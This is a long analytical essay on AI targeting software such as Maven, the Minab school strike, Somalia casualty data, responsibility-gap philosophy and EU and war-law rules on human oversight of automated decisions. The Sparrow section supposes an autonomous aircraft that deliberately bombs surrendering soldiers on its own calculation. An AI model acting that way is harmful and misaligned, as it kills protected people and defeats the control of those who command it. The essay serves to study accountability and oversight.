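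In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes. The officials said some people at Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. These people apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence had passed a check. This resembles the errors of omission in experiments on automation bias, except that Maven may have had no way to give such a warning.

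Pentagon teams set up to prevent civilian harm might have examined the site independently. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because of a misidentification. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who was likely to be present, and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the staff of several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

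Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The cuts could make them much slower. For example, if comparing a target with recent satellite images took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in two and a half days, while one person would need 25. The officials were not certain that a review would have raised doubts about the school, although its playground had been visible in satellite images for years.

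### Whether Maven was at fault

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

There is a good case for blaming people rather than the software. ARY News reports that, according to a preliminary inquiry, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. That error could have happened without AI, since an officer could have copied the same wrong entry from a printed list. People also decided to attack so many targets at once and to cut the civilian-harm teams, and the software could not have reversed either decision.

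Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they said it was not unusual for people to understand a tool such as Maven differently from how its contract describes it. If that happened here, a disclaimer in the contract would have protected Palantir more than it protected the school. Armies that buy such software could reduce the problem by telling every user which checks it does not perform and testing whether they remember.

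After the strike, Palantir added functions that review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that the check people had expected was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of fault.

Even so, an automated check might not have recognised the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes an experiment in which the start-up Vals gave AI models public satellite images of the site and asked them to mark military targets. The images showed the wall between the school and the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school most often, in 69% of trials when the researchers said the images were real. The experiment doesn't show that any of these models played a part in the strike. Vals also asked the models to find targets rather than verify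 one, so a system built for verification might do better.

Maven may have contributed by speeding up targeting, without introducing any error of its own. If 1% of the entries in a target database are out of date and nobody rechecks them, an army will hit one wrong site on average when it attacks 100 of the listed sites, and ten when it attacks 1,000. Faster software can therefore increase the number of mistaken strikes even if it handles every entry correctly.

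The reported evidence supports the claim that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, but it does not establish that the school in Minab would have been safe without Maven. Staff might have prepared fewer targets and spent longer on each, in which case someone might have noticed the playground. They might also have rushed through the same list by hand.

The sources also have their own interests. The officials were directly involved in the investigation and described failings in detail, but they spoke anonymously and may have opposed the staff cuts. Palantir has an interest in keeping a large customer. The Hindustan Times and Zee News repeat Bloomberg's account, so they do not confirm it independently.

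### The UN finding and the unpublished report

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the Minab strike and a strike in Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people.

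The duty to verify a target applies whether an army uses Maven or a paper map, so the finding does not depend on establishing what the software did. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding, although international courts could eventually use its evidence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

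The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026, and officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff they planned to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. There was no sign of a published report by mid-November.

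A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. The Pentagon can postpone the House deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as open. The House provision also would not require the report to be published.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

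However thorough the Minab report turns out to be, it covers only one strike, so it can't establish whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question for Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. US special forces used it at Baledogle airbase during their campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

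The analysis uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
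| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven may have helped the military carry out more strikes, but a decision to fight the war more aggressively would also have increased their number.

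The share of strikes that harmed civilians is a better measure of accuracy. It rose from about 9 of 64 strikes to just over 30 of 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Looser rules are the main rival explanation. The Intercept (2019) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions from the Obama years. Maven arrived about nine months later. The "before" period therefore includes roughly 15 months under the stricter rules and nine under the looser ones, while the "after" period seems to fall entirely under the looser ones. One would expect this change in rules to increase deaths per strike even if Maven had no effect.

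The looser rules applied in both the nine months before Maven arrived and the nine months after, so comparing those two periods would remove part of this problem. But the numbers would be small, and the intensity of the fighting could still have changed.

Strike records are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls Airwars' data an important source but warns that it can be hard to know who carried out a strike in Somalia because several forces operate there. Researchers who count only the strikes that the US acknowledges may miss covert ones, but counting every strike attributed to the US may include other countries' attacks.

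In 2018, a US drone strike killed a Somali woman and her young daughter. A secret military inquiry, which The Intercept obtained and the Pulitzer Center (2023) also published, acknowledged their deaths. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, the inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. It still cleared the team, on the grounds that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement.

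These problems also weaken the Somalia figures as evidence against Maven's supporters. If the looser rules made strikes more dangerous, total deaths could have risen even if Maven prevented some. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence of a benefit is therefore better supported than his headline's suggestion that AI increased the deaths. The Intercept itself says that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions from a large sample.

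Better research would need a record of how the military used AI in each strike, and the military may not always keep one. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a series of strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual strikes. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. But according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes.

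## Who answers for a decision that followed a score

Central Command said it did not know whether AI had helped choose its targets in Iraq, so it could not explain what part the software had played in the deaths. Better records would fix that problem, but some philosophers think a learning machine could do harm for which nobody would deserve blame, however complete the records were. They call this a *responsibility gap*. The law mostly deals with more practical questions, such as who owes the person harmed an explanation, and its answers are very different for a refused loan and a bombed house.

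### Why nobody might be to blame

The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different courses of action.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
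3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. The user often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the user lacks.
5. Neither of them has enough control, so it would be unjust to blame either.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower learns from the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the software had adjusted itself to the building. Matthias argues that even if the manufacturer could prove that waiting times would eventually fall to a minimum overall, this would not help to assign responsibility,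 because such statistics can't rule out a particular error.

Matthias dismisses statistics too quickly. People who can't foresee a particular error may still control how often errors happen. Suppose a bank's software wrongly marks 1,000 creditworthy applicants a year for refusal. Staff who have ten minutes for each file catch half of these errors, so 500 people are wrongly refused. A manager then cuts the time to one minute. Staff now catch only a tenth, and 900 people are wrongly refused. Nobody can say which refusals the cut caused, but the manager could have found out its effect beforehand and decided against it. By Matthias's own conditions, she is responsible for the 400 extra refusals.

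Another of Matthias's examples supports this reply. The programmers of a lung-cancer test designed it to miss very few cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because missing a cancer is worse and everyone knew the test's limits. That is a good defence, but it is a defence of somebody's decision about which errors to allow, and a patient can reasonably ask for the reasons behind that decision.

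The argument is also weaker for a credit formula or Tesla's Safety Score. Each stays the same until somebody changes it, so its owner can test it on past cases. The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning by trial and error while in use, because learning that way involves making some mistakes.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war-crime charge.

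His main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies "like vermin". Relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and why. Accidents with nobody to blame will still happen, but an army should not use a weapon that typically produces them.

Sparrow then argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled, much as adult children do things their parents can't answer for. There is a stronger case for blaming the commanding officer, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't select its target. Sparrow argues that the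 more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would raise the same concerns as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future.

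He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. The comparison makes the gap in responsibility easier to imagine, but it also suggests an answer, because most people would blame the adult who armed the child, even for a killing the adult did not order.

Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are still like artillery in this respect. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, although he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. But he describes a version of the problem that remains even when a person decides. Software marks an icon on a fighter pilot's display as an enemy, and the pilot fires. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible for firing if the icon is wrong.

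This case resembles Lavender or Maven much more than the bombing of the surrendering soldiers does. The pilot's responsibility should depend on what he could have checked in the time available and whether anyone had told him how often the icons were wrong. If he had no way of checking, the question is whether whoever approved the display for use in combat is responsible.

### Replies to the gap

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke similarly argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible. A commander who sends a poorly tested system into a town answers for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted which house it would hit.

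*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's reasoning relies on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. On this view, a machine that makes genuine decisions is responsible for them, and any other decisions it seems to make trace back to people. Sparrow's best answer is his example of child soldiers, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them.

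Another proposal is to fill the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Relatives of those killed would then know whom to hold responsible, and the office-holder could not complain of being treated unfairly. But if the office-holder has no power to change or stop the system, punishing that person does little to prevent further deaths. The proposal makes more sense if the office comes with the authority to withdraw the system.

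These replies are more convincing for scores than for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, because people make several identifiable decisions before anyone acts on a score. Someone chose medical cost as the label for need. By B.'s account, Israeli officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. Someone also decided that a junior suspect was not worth an hour of an analyst's time. These people could understand the risk without predicting what the software would do in a particular case.

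The people involved can also blame one another. The developer can point to the officer who set the threshold, the officer to the colleague who approved the name, and the colleague to the developer. Each may have a fair point, because many people contribute to this kind of harm. The practical solution is to decide, before the system is used, who must justify which choice.

Matthias later said, according to the Irish Times (2023), that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This view is more political than his original argument, since the people he has in mind have a great deal of control.

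### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is spread out, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator takes the blame when a complicated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers.

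Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Pipes that should have supplied more water were blocked because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

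The operators made the accident worse, which Elish does not deny, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident, and had told workers to save time on valve tests. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", by which they meant the operators' errors. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems, but it too stressed that the equipment would have coped without the human failures.

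Elish opens her paper, written before the operator was charged, with the crash in Tempe. The prosecutions later fitted the pattern, since the operator pleaded guilty to a crime and Uber faced no criminal charge. The example is imperfect because the operator was looking away from the road. The concept doesn't establish that the operator is innocent, so it is most useful for asking who else should share the blame.

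Elish bases the idea on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it is hard to tell how common the pattern is. The people using a system can also escape blame. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, complains that armies avoid accountability for civilian deaths by claiming they believed the system was reliable. In Somalia, an inquiry criticised a drone team's targeting but cleared the team because it had followed the rules of engagement. In either case, investigators may never examine the role of the people who chose the system and wrote the rules.

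### When human oversight protects the system

Lawmakers often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some say officials must be free to disregard its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

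Green finds two flaws in these policies. They expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are mostly unable to do. The policies also make it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm, because officials can tell critics that a person always has the final say. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker, so the law has created what Elish calls a crumple zone.

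The experiments on machine advice support much of the first claim, but mainly for tasks that the AI did better than the person. A rule requiring human review may therefore work well for some tasks and badly for others, and lawmakers rarely know which tasks are which when they write the rule.

Green would shift the burden from the caseworker to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a welfare office that planned to have staff check fraud flags would first have to test whether staff notice when a flag is wrong. If they missed nine out of ten wrong flags, the office could not rely on them as a safeguard.

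This test is demanding, and a government might object that nobody requires such evidence for ordinary human decisions. It would also be hard to apply to secret military software, although a parliamentary committee could examine the evidence in private. Still, the test is cheap compared with most government software, and it can expose a useless safeguard before anyone is harmed.

### GDPR and the meaning of "solely"

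The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), shows why Green's concern matters. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

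Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could pay someone to click "approve" on every recommendation and argue that the rule no longer applied. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the law's protections merely by setting up human review departments. European regulators try to prevent this in their guidance, which says that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

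The Amsterdam appeal court applied a test of this kind in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber had to show what its staff did, not merely that they were involved, and its evidence did not prove that their review was more than symbolic. The burden of proof belongs with Uber, because a driver has no way to find out what happened in an office in Kraków.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a harder situation, in which one company produces the score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman's score to a bank, which then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

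That argument would have left her with nobody to ask, because the bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, claimed to have decided nothing. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

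The court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose two lenders buy the same score from an agency. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while the other calls them, looks at their payslips and refuses 55. The agency has probably made an automated decision about the first lender's applicants but may not have made one about the second's. Its legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the score, so it has a reason to find out how they use it.

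The judgment addresses part of the responsibility gap. SCHUFA can be held responsible because it produced a number on which others strongly relied. Nobody has to prove that the agency could have predicted the refusal of this particular loan.

### What counts as an explanation

A right to an explanation does little to help people if a company can satisfy it with a page of formulas. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the credit agency to explain the assessment.

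The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data the agency had used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough.

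This kind of explanation lets the woman correct a wrong address or object that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she will pay a €10 bill. It describes what would have changed the score, but doesn't establish whether the score is a good measure of creditworthiness. An outsider would need records from many customers to test that, as the auditors of the health program did.

The agency also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. This greatly weakens the argument that the only alternative to secrecy is full publication.

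### New duties for platforms and AI developers

The EU's Platform Work Directive extends these rights for people who work through apps. It avoids the problem with "solely" by letting a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, a human must make the decision, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

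The directive also tries to give human reviewers real power over automated decisions, so that they don't just take the blame for them. Platforms must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to supervise and override their automated systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding a decision. At least every two years, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers. If this works as intended, a driver who loses an account over a fraud score will no longer have to prove that no human was involved in the decision.

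EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for its protections, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until it becomes national law. The quality of the human decisions will also depend on enforcement, since a tired employee with a hundred cases an hour could still sign every letter without properly reviewing the case.

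The EU's AI Act puts duties on those who build and use systems it classes as high-risk, including many for credit scoring, hiring and managing workers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, remain aware of automation bias, and stop the system.

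Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings had only small effects in several of the experiments described earlier. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is more promising. It does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the supervisors catch, which is the direct test Green wants.

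Article 14 is not yet in force for most of these uses. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as those that score credit or rank job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not require human supervision of a military program that ranks people as targets. The Act's preamble justifies this exemption partly on the grounds that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

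### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this duty part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

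What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and armies can point to a lack of time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that they can't use this excuse if they created the time pressure themselves. An army that adopts software to attack faster should not be able to cite that speed as its reason for not checking.

This is an interpretation of the law, not a court ruling, but it is persuasive for many targets. A rocket launcher may move within minutes, so the military value of speed could justify a shorter check. An army has no comparable reason to hurry when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The school in Minab had been separate from the military compound for about a decade.

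According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That is correct if one team handles every strike in turn, but twenty teams working at the same time would have almost 29 minutes for each. The time officers have therefore depends partly on staffing, which supports Human Rights Watch's argument that the pressure is often self-imposed.

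The article acknowledges that armies can't keep their present form of review at the speed AI makes possible, and recommends that they redesign it. Among other ideas, it proposes a second AI system that looks for legal and strategic objections to each recommended target. Such a system might catch an outdated record, but it could also give officers another reason to assume that someone or something has already checked the target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

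### The intent needed for a war crime

An army can break the duty to verify without anyone in it committing a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. An attack on a military target can also be a crime if the attacker knows it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. In general, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

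Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a baker whom software has wrongly marked as a fighter. The first knows the man is a baker, so his approval is a war crime. The second honestly believes the software, so he does not intend to attack a civilian. The third suspects that the list is unreliable but doesn't check. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's wording seems to require more than a suspicion, so the third officer might well escape conviction at the International Criminal Court.

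A senior commander who approves 1,000 strikes from a list that is 90% accurate can expect about 100 of the marked people to be civilians, but he doesn't know which ones. The statute doesn't settle whether knowing the error rate amounts to knowing that he is attacking civilians, and a defence lawyer would argue that every strike was aimed at a suspected fighter. This is Matthias's problem with statistics in a criminal trial, where the answer can decide whether the commander goes to prison.

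Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But this requires a crime, and the second officer hasn't committed one. In IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of existing doctrines that could close such gaps for autonomous weapons. Lowering the standard to recklessness or negligence would make more commanders liable, but it would also mean convicting people of very serious crimes for carelessness.

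A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual is guilty. In principle, this makes a responsibility gap less troubling for the victims, but their relatives usually have no international court in which they can sue the state themselves.

### National rules and the UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The version issued in January 2023 does not define the appropriate level, so it can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and uses them.

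The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out much of what happened in the cases described earlier, such as software recommending a building to an officer without firing anything itself. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that regulators have concentrated on autonomous weapons and wrongly treated decision support systems as harmless aids. They think these systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, even though a person formally makes them.

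The international talks are similarly divided. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Their mandate is to prepare elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. They work by consensus, so a few governments can block a result. Separately, UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on military AI more generally, including decision support. Because they were informal, these exchanges could not themselves create binding rules.

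Governments disagree about whether new law is necessary. More than 120 support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have resisted one, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on responsible military AI that it launched in 2023. The Israeli military says that when its own systems are used, analysts must independently verify every target. If they do so in practice, that would answer much of the criticism.

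Human Rights Watch considers the voluntary declarations too vague, because general talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties that states already have. It has called for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, to last until states guarantee, among other things, that people can understand and trace what the systems do and that the systems work no faster than their users can follow. It also supports a treaty on autonomous weapons.

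The ICRC takes a position between a general moratorium and reliance on existing law. Since 2021, it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or have effects people can't sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. It has also called for human control and judgement in military decisions that endanger lives. Viveros Álvarez's article on the ICRC's blog gives her own, firmer view. She opposes relying on AI to identify and select targets, and thinks the legal reviews states must carry out for new weapons should also cover decision support systems.

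A moratorium would be simple to state but hard to verify, since an army could say that software had only "informed" a decision. It might also remove tools that help protect civilians, such as a program that warns of a nearby hospital. Relying on existing law also has a weakness, because that law depends on investigations that armies mostly carry out themselves and often keep secret.

### Reasons, records and the right to object

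The rules differ most in what they offer to the person on the receiving end of a score.

| Rules | Who must give reasons | What records they require | Who can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that made the automated decision, which can include the company that produced the score | General evidence of compliance, but no log of every decision | The person affected, through the organisation, a data-protection authority or a court |
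| Platform Work Directive | The platform, in writing if it closes or suspends an account | Information about the systems and regular evaluations of their effects | The worker, who must get a reply within two weeks |
| AI Act | The organisation using certain high-risk systems | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months | The person affected can seek an explanation and complain to a regulator |
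| Law of war | No general duty to give reasons to victims or relatives | No standard log of how an army chose a target | Mainly military investigators and prosecutors, while relatives depend on national procedures |

The civilian rules are far from complete. The logs required by the AI Act may be deleted before anyone discovers a problem, and the Act does not entitle a person who gets an explanation to have the decision changed. But a borrower or driver can at least identify an organisation that owes them an answer, and can go to an outside authority if the answer is poor.

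A family in Gaza or Minab can't do much of this. The person who was scored may be dead, and the relatives may not know that a score existed. Armies also have better reasons for secrecy than credit agencies, because a published list of warning signs would help fighters avoid showing them. An army can't reasonably send a suspect the evidence in advance and wait two weeks for his reply.

An army could still save, for each target, the score, the threshold in force that day, the other evidence the officer opened, the time spent on it and the name of the person who approved the strike. War on the Rocks points out that investigators reviewing the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do that if nobody can trace how a program came to recommend a target.

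The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests how outsiders could use such records without making them public. Under the judgment, the credit agency must show its secrets to a court or regulator, even if the customer never sees them in full. A judge or inspector with security clearance could examine a targeting file in the same way, then tell the family whether the officer had checked the target and who had set the threshold.
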